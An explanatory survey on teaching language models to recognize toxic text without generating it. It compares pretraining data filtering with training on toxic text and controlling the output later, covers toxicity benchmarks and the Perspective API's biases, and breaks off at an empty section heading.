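# Teaching language models to recognize harmful text without generating it

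## What recognizing and generating harmful text mean for a language model

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word or part of a word that could come next in a text. Developers usually build one in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large corpus, much of it from the web. In post-training, developers train it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Web text contains insults, slurs, threats and pornography, and a model that has learned to predict such text can also produce it, so many developers remove it before pretraining. Yet people also use language models to screen comments for abuse and to explain what offensive messages mean, and both tasks require some familiarity with such text. Researchers disagree about how much removing it weakens a model at these tasks. Instead of removing toxic text, developers can train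 on it like any other text and control the model's output afterwards, or they can keep it in the model's input without training the model to predict it.

### Next-token prediction

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a document, the model takes in the tokens up to that point and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then computes a loss, a number that is small if the model gave the actual next token a high probability and large if it gave it a low one. Suppose the text so far is "The dog chased the" and the next word is "cat". The loss is small if the model gave "cat" a probability of 60 percent, and much larger if it gave it 1 percent. After each batch of text, the program adjusts the model's internal weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

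To generate text, a program uses the same probabilities to pick a token, either by taking the most probable one or by making a weighted random draw, then appends it to the text and runs the model again. Any training that raises the probability of a word in some context therefore makes the model more likely to write it there.

The same loss also indirectly trains the model to understand text. At each position the model computes a long list of numbers, its activations, and later positions can use the activations at earlier ones through attention. Words that follow an insult are easier to predict if the activations at the insult encode that it was an insult and whom it was aimed at, so the loss on later words shapes how the model represents earlier ones. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary next-token prediction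 entangles understanding with generation, and that developers can separate them by treating the loss differently from token to token. The separation is unlikely to be complete, because a model that predicts an insult well has also learned the signs that one is coming, which is a kind of understanding too.

### One sentence under three treatments

A web page might contain the sentence "The customer called the waiter a [INSULT], and the manager asked her to leave", where [INSULT] stands for a word that a toxicity classifier would flag.

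| Treatment | What the model has in its input | What training rewards it for predicting |
|---|---|---|
| Document removed | Nothing from the page | Nothing from the page |
| Document kept | The whole sentence | Every word, including [INSULT] after "called the waiter a" |
| Insult kept as context only | The whole sentence | Every word except [INSULT] |

Ordinary training on the sentence "She called the waiter a [insult], and the manager asked her to leave" teaches the model that the insult can follow "called the waiter a" and that a request to leave can follow the insult. Removing the page from the training data discards both lessons and everything else on the page. Context-only training doesn't reward the model for predicting the insult, but it keeps the second lesson because the model still has to predict "and the manager asked her to leave" with the insult in view. This doesn't forbid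 the insult, and the model may still give it some probability because of other text it has learned from.

Real filters are rarely as precise as the placeholder suggests. The classifier that Wang and colleagues used scores whole sentences. If it flagged this one, the model would get no reward for any word in it and would have to learn the lesson from the sentences after it. A filter can also delete only the flagged spans instead of the whole document, but this leaves gaps in the text, so the manager might throw out a customer for no visible reason.

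### Toxic text, and what a model can do with it

Toxic text is text that a classifier or human raters mark as insulting, hateful, threatening, profane or sexually explicit. The definition has to include who does the marking because there is no neutral test. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) stress that a "toxic" document in their experiments is one that triggers an automated classifier, whether or not a human reader would consider it toxic.

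Definitions also differ in scope. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) counts text as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave a conversation. The paper comes from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the most widely used toxicity classifier. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) labels only hate, defined as abuse aimed at group characteristics such as religion or ethnic origin. "You are a moron" is toxic under the first definition but not hate under the second. A calm claim that some ethnic group is stupid is hate under the second definition, but a classifier that relies on swearwords may miss it.

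In ordinary speech, "recognition" covers three distinct abilities. Detection is telling harmful text from harmless text. Sorting is identifying the kind of harm, such as a threat or a sexual remark, and its target. Discussion is saying anything a person might want said about the text or in reply to it, such as why a word is a slur, what a threatening letter demands, or how to answer an abusive customer.

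A model can be decent at detecting offensive text but poor at explaining what the text implies. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset in which annotators judged whether a post was offensive, whether it was sexual and whether it targeted a group, and then wrote out the stereotype it implied. The researchers trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to produce both the judgements and the stereotypes. On F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms, GPT-2 reached 78.8 for offensiveness and 69.9 for whether a post targeted a group. Its written explanations were weaker. It tended to produce a generic stereotype about the group instead of the one the post implied, and it did best when the post and the stereotype shared words. GPT-2 is far weaker than current models, so this result doesn't indicate how well they can explain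 such posts.

Discussing harmful text also blurs the line between recognizing and generating it. A model may have to write a slur to explain it, and it has to state an implied stereotype to explain that. Training that makes harmful words improbable in every context could in principle make a model worse at discussing harmful text without making it worse at detecting it, and a detection score would not reflect that.

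### Measuring recognition

Four datasets supply the test questions in much of this research. Civil Comments contains reader comments from a plugin for independent news sites. The plugin closed in 2017. Borkan and colleagues added labels, using the rating guidelines Jigsaw had published for its own classifier. About ten people rated each comment, and some comments had more than a hundred raters, according to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023). The score in each of seven categories, including threat and insult, is the share of raters who said the category applied. The Social Bias Frames posts come from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites.

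The other two datasets are deliberately hard. For *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) prompted OpenAI's GPT-3 to write toxic and benign statements about 13 minority groups, almost all without a slur or swearword. Human annotators who checked part of the dataset judged 94.5 percent of the toxic examples to be hate speech. For DynaHate, Vidgen and colleagues paid annotators over four rounds to write entries that would fool a classifier, and retrained the classifier on the results of each round. About half the entries in the later rounds are small edits of other entries that flip the label, for example by changing the target from an ethnic group to the local council.

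| Dataset | Who wrote the text | Entries | Share marked harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Readers of news sites | 1.8 million | 8% |
| Social Bias Frames | Users of Reddit, Twitter and hate sites | 44,671 | about 45% |
| ToxiGen | GPT-3 | 274,186 | 50% |
| DynaHate | Annotators trying to fool a classifier | 41,255 | 54% |

All of these labels are judgments, and annotators can disagree about them. In Social Bias Frames, two annotators agreed 76 percent of the time on whether a post was offensive, which limits what we can conclude from any model's score.

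Researchers test a model on such data in one of three ways. The first is to fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples until it works as a classifier. Longpre and colleagues did this with Social Bias Frames, DynaHate and ToxiGen. They fine-tuned every pretrained model in the same way, so systematic differences in the final scores should come from pretraining. This method measures how good a starting point each model is, but not what it recognized before fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning data contains plenty of toxic text and a model that began behind may catch up. Fine-tuned classifiers can also learn the habits of particular annotators. Vidgen and colleagues found that performance dropped substantially on entries by people who had written none of the training set.

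A prompted verdict requires no further training. The researcher shows the model a comment, asks whether it is toxic and compares the answer with the label. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large benchmark suite known as HELM, includes Civil Comments as a task of this type, with answers about one token long. This is the closest of the three to practical use, and a correct answer shows that the model can use what it has learned. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have failed to follow the instruction or the wording of the prompt may have affected its answer. Both are plausible for a small model that has had no post-training.

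The last method, the linear probe, tests what information the model's activations carry. Wang and colleagues ran comments from Civil Comments through each of their models, recorded the activations in the last layer and fitted a classifier that only computes a weighted sum of them. They used 8,000 comments to fit each probe and 2,000 to test it, half of them toxic. A high score means that the activations carry the information in an easily extracted form. It does not mean that the model uses the information when it answers a question or chooses its next word, since the probe does the classifying. A model could score well on a probe and still answer a veiled threat as if it were small talk. A low score does not prove that the model lacks the information, which may be in an earlier layer or in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

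Researchers usually report probe results as an AUROC, the chance that the classifier scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one. For example, if three harmful comments score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, there are twelve pairs of one harmful and one harmless comment. The 0.9 is higher than all four harmless scores, while the 0.6 and the 0.4 are each higher than three. The harmful comment therefore scores higher in ten of the twelve pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ordering would give 1.

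AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score in the example were halved, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but a moderator who removed everything above 0.5 would now remove nothing. AUROC also doesn't depend on how common harmful text is, which makes comparisons between datasets easier but can make a classifier look better than it is. In a set of 1,000 comments with 80 toxic ones, the proportion in Civil Comments, a classifier that catches 90 percent of toxic comments and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest would flag 72 toxic comments and 92 harmless ones.

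### Measuring generation

To measure how readily a model writes toxic text, researchers give it the beginning of a text and score what it adds. The standard set of these prompts is *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). It contains the first halves of 100,000 sentences from a corpus of English web pages, with a quarter of the sentences drawn from each of four bands of toxicity. About 22,000 of the prompts are toxic themselves, and the others look innocuous.

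Gehman and colleagues had each model continue each prompt 25 times, for up to 20 tokens. Jigsaw's classifier, the Perspective API, then scored every continuation from 0 to 1. The researchers reported the worst score among each prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over the prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one continuation that reached 0.5. For GPT-3, this share was 0.50 on the non-toxic prompts and 0.87 on the toxic ones. Because one continuation is enough to count a prompt, the share can be 0.50 even when few continuations are toxic. If every attempt carried the same independent risk, a risk of under 3 percent would produce that share.

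Later studies used prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with different procedures. Wang and colleagues used 2,000 of them and had the model pick its most probable token at every step, which yields a single continuation per prompt. Longpre and colleagues added prompts about gender, race and religion and measured the share of continuations with a high toxicity score. Toxicity figures from different studies are therefore rarely comparable, even when they all use RealToxicityPrompts.

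### The Perspective API as filter and grader

Jigsaw launched the Perspective API in 2017 as a free service that scores short texts for toxicity. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, a position paper criticizing the field's dependence on the API, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 29 papers that used it to filter pretraining data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Longpre and colleagues chose it because earlier work had found it far more accurate than word lists and other simple rules.

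The scoring service is less dependable on machine-written text, which is what it has to grade in a generation test. Gehman and colleagues compared its scores with their own judgements and found 88 percent agreement on 100 web documents, but 80 percent on 100 passages written by GPT-2. The correlation also fell from 0.83 to 0.65, though both samples were small.

Researchers also disagree about what a score means. Gehman and colleagues treat it as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reply that Jigsaw normalized the scores against a dataset that was half toxic, a mix that no real corpus resembles. If a score of 0.5 means a 50% chance that a text is toxic in that dataset, the same score means only a 5% chance in a corpus where 5% of texts are toxic.

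Perspective has known biases as well. Borkan and colleagues tested its first version on simple artificial sentences, pairing harmless ones that contained the word "homosexual" with toxic ones from the rest of the set. It scored the toxic sentence higher in only 43 percent of the pairs, which is worse than chance. A later version did so in 91 percent. Hartmann and colleagues collect further cases in which Perspective flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often, and misses hate that uses no obvious slur. They also concede that its faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it, so a competitor with a cleaner record may have had less scrutiny.

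These errors do more damage when the same tool filters the training data and grades the finished model, as in the experiments by Longpre and colleagues. Hateful text that Perspective misses stays in the corpus, the model learns to write it, and Perspective misses it again in the output. Harmless text that Perspective wrongly flags is removed from the corpus, and a model that writes less of it gets a better safety score. Both errors make the filter look more successful than it was. The problem mainly affects results about generation, because the recognition tests that Longpre and colleagues used have labels from other sources. Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by filtering with a different classifier and using Perspective only to grade. Their results still depend partly on Perspective, because their recognition test was Civil Comments, whose raters worked from Perspective's guidelines.

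Jigsaw also retrained the model behind the service without fixed version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Pozzobon and others rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a newer version, and the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49 percent. Scores for two models graded years apart may therefore not be comparable.

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will operate until 31 December 2026 and stopped taking new requests for access in February 2026. Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets so that researchers can still examine the old labels. These scores don't cover text from future models, so anyone who wants to compare a 2027 model with the ones in these studies will need a different scorer and will have to use it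 to score the older models too.

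## The case for removing toxic text from pretraining

Supporters of filtering argue that a model is less likely to write insults if it saw fewer of them in training. Comparisons between existing models fit this argument. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) note that 4.3 percent of the documents in GPT-2's training corpus scored at least 0.5 for toxicity on the Perspective API, compared with 0.6 percent in C4, a cleaned corpus of web pages. When GPT-2 wrote 25 passages without a prompt, at least one was toxic 33 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for a model that Welbl and colleagues trained on C4. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

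If developers train a model on everything and rely on post-training to make it behave, anyone who can download its weights can easily undo the post-training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier attempts to make such safeguards resist tampering and found that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently removed them. If a model never learned something, an attacker has no suppressed ability to restore and has to teach it from scratch, which takes more data and computing time.

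Developers who remove toxic text from pretraining can still detect abuse by training a separate classifier on labelled examples. Welbl and colleagues built a toxicity classifier from BERT, a small Google model pretrained on Wikipedia and books. After one pass through Civil Comments, it classified 96.8 percent of held-out comments correctly, though only about 8 percent of Civil Comments is toxic, so a classifier that called everything harmless would be right about 92 percent of the time. Developers who filter pretraining data with a classifier already have a working detector, which they can also run on prompts and outputs as a guard model. But such a detector only returns a score, so it can't help the main model explain a slur or answer an abusive customer.

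### How filters find toxic text

The crudest filter is a word list. The C4 dataset excludes every page that contains any word from a public list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 with and without this filter and found that it removed 8 percent of the documents but 21 percent of the tokens, presumably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

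Word lists also miss abuse in ordinary vocabulary. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that a different word list flagged 0.01 percent of the documents left in C4, while a classifier flagged 5.75 percent. The classifier's figure is probably too high, because one flagged sentence was enough to count a whole document as toxic. Perspective's estimate for the same corpus was 0.6 percent, so a developer who wants to remove the toxic text has to choose among three very different estimates of how much there is.

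Classifiers can take some account of context. A developer trains a small model on labelled comments, scores every document with it and deletes those above a threshold. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), a guide to building pretraining corpora, describes one such classifier, trained on 320,000 examples from Jigsaw's datasets and meant to reproduce Perspective's scores. A classifier like this can keep repeating Perspective's judgements, including its mistakes, after the service itself has ended.

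A filter can also remove individual sentences rather than whole documents. To filter Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) trained two fast classifiers on Jigsaw comments, one for hate and one for sexually explicit text. They ran both on every sentence from the web and deleted only those that scored above a threshold. For the Reddit portion, they also excluded 26,123 forums that Reddit had banned or that carried sexually explicit material.

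Soldaini and colleagues tested two thresholds for filtering out toxic text by training models of 1.2 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens. The lenient threshold removed 5.5 to 7.3 percent of the text, and the strict one removed 29.1 to 34.9 percent. The strict threshold generally gave better benchmark scores, but the researchers used the lenient one because they needed enough text. Removing a lot of text therefore doesn't necessarily harm a model's general ability, but none of the eight benchmarks tested whether a model could recognize toxic text.

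Developers can combine filtering methods to save computation. O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered biology text rather than toxic text, first searched for listed terms and sent only documents with at least two of them to a classifier. The search cleared about 92 percent of documents without further checks. The classifier stage used less than 1 percent as much computation as training the model.

### What developers disclose

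In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and sorted the filtering methods into eight types. The reports on Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma describe toxicity classifiers, and Falcon's developers blocked whole web addresses. Google's report on Gemini, by contrast, says only that the company removes harmful content in line with its policies. The survey found no mention of filtering harmful text in the reports on DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, though their developers may have filtered it without reporting it. Stranisci and Hardmeier also found that developers had become less open about their filters and more interested in post-training.

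Some of the surveyed developers rely on "quality" filters, which keep pages that resemble a trusted source. These are a poor substitute for a toxicity filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained a quality filter to favor pages like those that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. It removed 45 percent of sentences but kept 69 percent of those that other filters had flagged as harmful.

Most of the surveyed reports date from 2024 or earlier. Anthropic published a detailed account of a pretraining filter in August 2025, but the filter was experimental and targeted text about weapons. Neither the surveyed reports nor Anthropic's account shows how much toxic text developers remove from the pretraining data of 2026 models.

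### Early experiments with filtered corpora

Researchers at the Canadian company Cohere used a language model itself as the filter. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, wrote "trigger phrases", short statements typical of the rhetoric they wanted to remove, such as a white supremacist slogan. They appended each phrase to the opening of each document and had a model of 1.5 billion parameters compute how probable the phrase was as a continuation. A racist tract makes a racist slogan a plausible next sentence, while a recipe does not. For a document *d* and trigger phrases *t*, the score was

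score(*d*) = max over *t* of log p(*t* | *d*),

and the researchers removed documents whose score exceeded a threshold. Memory limits meant that document and phrase together could fill only 384 tokens, so the method could miss abuse further down a page.

Eleven Cohere employees then labelled a sample. They judged 9.43 percent of the documents in the highest-scoring tenth to be harmful, about fourteen times the rate of 0.66 percent among the rest. But 83 percent of the documents in that tenth were harmless, and another 5.86 percent explained or condemned abuse. By these figures, removing the entire tenth would have left nearly two-fifths of the harmful documents in the corpus. Ngo and colleagues finally chose a threshold that removed 3.7 percent of the corpus.

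The researchers trained models of 355 million parameters on different versions of the data. Models trained on data that had passed both a word list and the likelihood filter wrote less toxic text, according to Perspective, than models trained on unfiltered data or on data that had passed the word list alone. The unfiltered model still did best on two standard tests of word prediction. Models trained with both filters did better on these tests than those trained with the word list alone, so the likelihood filter was not the main cause of the drop. Filtering this way also requires first training a fairly large model on data that includes the toxic text, because models of 128 and 355 million parameters scored documents unreliably.

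Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind ran a larger experiment in the same year. They scored the documents in C4 with Perspective, removed those above one of three thresholds, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each resulting version. They tested each model on RealToxicityPrompts. The last three columns below give the share of cases in which at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5.

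| Highest score allowed in training data | Documents kept | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

Perspective both filtered the training data and scored the models' output, but human raters also judged the filtered models' output less toxic. Their ratings suggest the strictest filter may have worked better than the table indicates. After strong filtering, most of the continuations that Perspective scored as very likely toxic were harmless to human readers. Of the most heavily filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2 percent contained the word "gay".

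The strictest filter hurt the model's general performance. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 50.1 to 34.9 percent, and overall loss on C4 rose to about that of an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. Some of this damage may come from discarding 78 percent of the documents, regardless of their content. But compared with that smaller model, the filtered model predicted the least toxic documents slightly better, with a loss of 2.47 against 2.55, and the most toxic documents much worse, at 3.52 against 2.91. Supporters of filtering want this pattern, in which the model is specifically bad at predicting toxic text.

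Filtering reduced the generation of toxic text more than it reduced the ability to recognize it. Welbl and colleagues fitted linear probes for toxicity to the unfiltered model and the most heavily filtered one, and got F1 scores of 0.78 and 0.73, respectively. They call this drop modest, but Longpre and colleagues later found that filtering also hurt fine-tuned classifiers.

Welbl and colleagues also tested filtering the model's output instead of its training data. A model trained on unfiltered data wrote up to four drafts, and a separate classifier accepted the first one it scored as clean enough, or the least toxic if none passed. This cut the rate to 0.31 on toxic prompts and 0.05 on non-toxic ones, lower than even the strictest training filter achieved. Combining the two methods brought the rates down to 0.08 and 0.01. The case for removing toxic text is therefore stronger as an extra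 layer of protection than as the only one. This is particularly true for a developer who controls how people use the model, since someone who downloads the weights can switch off the output filter.

### Weapons knowledge as a different target

More recent filtering experiments have concentrated on dangerous knowledge. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe Anthropic's attempt to remove text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways of detecting such text and chose a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written set of rules, did slightly better on test documents, with an F1 of 0.96 against 0.94, but was too expensive to run on the whole corpus.

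When Chen and colleagues used a second classifier to check the small model's results, the filter stopped working, and the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones they had used to test the classifiers. A filter's accuracy on test documents is therefore weak evidence of how it will change a trained model.

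Chen and colleagues used the small model alone as the filter and pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and the other on the same number of unfiltered documents. Filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7 to 30.8 percent on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for weapons knowledge. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the filter removed a third of the margin above chance. The absolute change is small because the unfiltered model's accuracy was already low. Performance on general knowledge, science, coding and prose did not decline significantly. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the weapons knowledge, and they don't state whether Anthropic filters the data for its released models this way.

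O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on hazardous biology. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as the best post-training safeguards. They showed no loss of unrelated abilities, but they could still use hazardous information when the researchers put it in the prompt.

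These results don't transfer easily to insults. Hazardous knowledge consists of particular facts that a model can't readily work out, and an answer that is almost right may be useless to an attacker. But a model needs only everyday words to write an insult, and an abusive prompt already supplies the tone. This may be why the most heavily filtered model of Welbl and colleagues still wrote something toxic in response to 41 percent of toxic prompts. Filtering out toxic text is also more likely to remove knowledge that users need, since every moderator needs to know what an insult looks like, while few users need to know how to make a virus more dangerous.

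The argument that filtered models resist tampering is also weaker for toxic text. Neither Ngo and colleagues nor Welbl and colleagues measured how quickly fine-tuning would teach a filtered model to be abusive. The evidence comes from filtering biology text, and abuse is probably much easier to teach than biology.

### Whose language disappears

The main objection to filtering is that it also removes harmless text by and about minorities. Dodge and colleagues estimated the dialect of each document in C4 with a statistical model built from tweets. The word list had removed 42 percent of documents in African-American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent in White-aligned English. African-American English made up 0.07 percent of documents in the finished corpus. By the same figures, its share would have been only about 0.11 percent without the list, so the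 list worsened the scarcity but was not its main cause.

Much of what the list removed was not pornography. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31 percent fell into largely sexual groups, and other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. Dodge and colleagues read 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22 percent of those with "lesbian" and 36 percent of those with "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual. The list correctly removed most of these documents, but it also discarded discussions of same-sex marriage. Dodge and colleagues advise against using word lists at all.

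Filtering training data with a classifier can still harm a model's predictions more for some groups than for others. Welbl and colleagues' unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but the model trained on data filtered with Perspective did worse on text about the women. Among ethnic groups, filtering worsened predictions most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted better than text about European Americans. Filtering also worsened predictions more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in White-aligned English, which the unfiltered model already predicted better.

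Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found similar harm, but they did not test pretraining filters. They took an already trained GPT-2 model and either trained it further on non-toxic comments or used a toxicity classifier or a second language model to steer and screen its output. They measured the effect partly by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity. Crowdworkers also judged the altered models worse at continuing prompts in African-American English.

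Xu and colleagues trace the bias to the labelled comments used to build these methods. Annotators who don't know African-American English mistake it for abuse, and because abusers often target minorities, words such as "Muslim" appear disproportionately in toxic comments. A classifier trained on these labels is biased wherever a developer uses it. Supporters of removal can fairly answer that output control has the same problem, since that is where Xu and colleagues found it. But removal makes the error harder to correct, because a developer can replace a biased output filter quickly but has to pretrain the model again to restore missing text.

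Stranisci and Hardmeier applied seven filters to samples of web pages from August 2024 and counted how many mentions of named people each filter removed. The word list used to filter C4 removed 4.2 percent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of mentions of Western men. Perspective, set to remove only sentences that scored at least 0.8, removed 0.13 and 0.11 percent. The five filters that were word lists or toxicity classifiers all removed a larger share of mentions of Western women than of Western men. Pornography is part of the reason, since the most frequently removed occupation among Western women was pornographic actor. Some of these removals are therefore intended, which makes the pattern less troubling than the dialect results. The size of the loss also depends heavily on the filter, and a cautious classifier removes very little.

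### Filters that separate discussion from abuse

Supporters of removal can reply that these losses come from bad filters and that better ones would spare harmless text. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) offers a basis for a better filter by dividing web pages into safe, topical and toxic. A topical page, such as a history of race riots or a guide to suicide prevention, discusses a harm, while a toxic page does harm by promoting hatred or encouraging suicide. Older filters often confuse the two because both use the same words.

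The distinction between discussing hate and expressing it matters because discussion is far more common. Mendu and colleagues had GPT-4o label a million pages from C4. For hate and violence, it marked 2.8 percent of pages as topical and 0.3 percent as toxic. A filter based on subject alone would remove about nine pages of discussion for each page of abuse. Those pages would include reporting, history and criticism that could teach a model what abuse is and why people object to it.

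Current tools make this distinction unevenly. On 491 expert-labelled pages, the GPT-4o prompt reached an F1 of 0.83 for toxic pages overall, and Perspective reached 0.63. Since GPT-4o is too expensive to run on a whole corpus, Mendu and colleagues trained a small model, HarmFormer, to imitate its labels. HarmFormer scored 0.91 on sexual content but only 0.51 on hate and violence, the category closest to what most people mean by toxic text. Judged by GPT-4o's labels, it missed 56 percent of the toxic pages in that category, and 41 percent of the pages it flagged were mistakes. News reports that quote hateful statements without endorsing them caused many of the errors.

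A filter that judges intent can also treat dialects unfairly, and Mendu and colleagues did not test theirs on African-American English. Their work makes it plausible that a developer could remove abuse and keep the discussion of it. But they did not train a language model on the filtered data, so their work doesn't show whether such a model would recognize abuse as well as one trained on the unfiltered data.

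## The case for training on toxic text and controlling the output later

Supporters of keeping toxic text in pretraining argue that a developer can suppress a behaviour more precisely if the model represents it clearly. Training on plenty of abuse should give a model a distinct internal signal for it, separate from its signals for anger, sex or the names of minorities, and later training can act on that signal without disturbing much else. If most of the abuse is filtered out, the model may still generate insults, as the filtered models of Welbl and colleagues did, but its signal for them is likely to be weaker and mixed with others. Filtering would then make the remaining toxicity harder to remove.

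Developers who take this approach accept a more toxic model at the end of pretraining because they expect a better one after post-training. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) divides the methods for controlling output later into three families: updating the model's weights, changing how it picks tokens as it writes, and shifting its activations. The main evidence for the approach comes from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), in which Li, Chen and colleagues added toxic text to the pretraining data of small models and then tried several of these methods on them.

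### Feature entanglement

A feature is a property of text that a model represents, such as whether the text is toxic or whether it is in French. Models often encode a feature as a direction in their activation space, which is why a linear probe can detect it. They represent more features than their activations have dimensions, so some of the directions have to overlap. Researchers call this superposition, and it makes it hard to edit one feature alone. If the directions for toxicity and religion overlap, pushing the activations away from toxicity also changes what the model writes about religion.

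Li and colleagues measure the overlap with a quantity they call entanglement. If *v*ᵢ is a vector of length 1 that points along feature *i*, then

entanglement(*i*) = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|.

The product is 0 when two directions are at right angles and 1 when they are identical. The absolute value is there because opposite directions interfere as much as identical ones do.

Li and colleagues first studied entanglement in a toy model that was too small to keep its features apart. Its training data came from three random processes, each of which produced its own four sequences from a shared set of four symbols. The model therefore had to learn twelve features but had only four numbers to represent each position. However a model arranges twelve directions in four dimensions, the most entangled one cannot score below 0.43. The researchers made one process rarer than the other two,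 varied how rare it was, and trained ten models on each mixture. When the process was rarest, its features were more entangled than the rest. As its share of the data grew, their entanglement fell sharply towards the average for the other features, which was about 0.8.

Toxicity in a cleaned corpus is analogous to the rare process, so adding toxic text should make toxicity easier to isolate. The analogy is loose because toxicity is much broader than a repeated sequence of symbols, and a real model has far more than four dimensions. The toy result gives a reason to expect the effect in a language model, but the evidence has to come from experiments on language models.

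### Models trained on 4chan

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 mixed with posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 5 percentage points, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture, using different random seeds. They treat C4 as almost entirely clean and 4chan as almost entirely toxic, and they describe 25 percent as a deliberate exaggeration that no developer should copy.

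The added text had little effect on general ability. Average accuracy on eight standard benchmarks, reported in the paper's appendix, stayed between 51 and 52 percent for every mixture. On MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge, accuracy rose from 31.2 percent without 4chan to 32.8 percent with 20 percent 4chan, then fell back to 31.4. Those models all trained on the same number of tokens, so extra training did not cause the small rise. However, guessing would give 25 percent, so neither test leaves much room to detect damage.

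Li and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognize toxic text. They gave each model four worked examples, then asked it to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a statement from ToxiGen was toxic. Detection improved consistently as the share of 4chan data rose, although the paper shows this result in a plot, not a table. Longpre and colleagues had found an effect in the same direction when they removed the least toxic documents from a corpus instead of the most toxic ones.

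Linear probes supported the same conclusion. OLMo-1B has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each, and a head is a component that brings in information from earlier tokens. For each of the 384 heads, the researchers recorded activations at the last token of 8,960 ToxiGen texts, fitted a probe to four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. On average, the probes were about one point more accurate in the model trained with 25 percent 4chan data than in the model trained with none (95 percent confidence interval, 0.67 to 1.18 points). That gain is small, but the model trained on 4chan also had more heads with unusually high accuracy. This matters more for later control because steering uses only the best heads.

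The probe results and the yes-or-no answers therefore agree, and the flat benchmark scores suggest that the gain was specific to toxicity. But both tests used ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups, and the added text came from a board with a reputation for attacking such groups. The models may have become better at recognizing this kind of hate but not threats or sexual harassment.

Li and colleagues also fitted probes to a different dataset of comments and listed the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the model trained on C4 alone and about 11 for the one trained on C4 and 4chan. Both lists also include names of groups ("Gay" in the first, "Jew" and "Jews" in the second). A direction that partly encodes who gets attacked has the same flaw as a classifier that flags every mention of a minority. Steering a model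 away from that direction could make it avoid discussing those groups.

### Inference-time intervention

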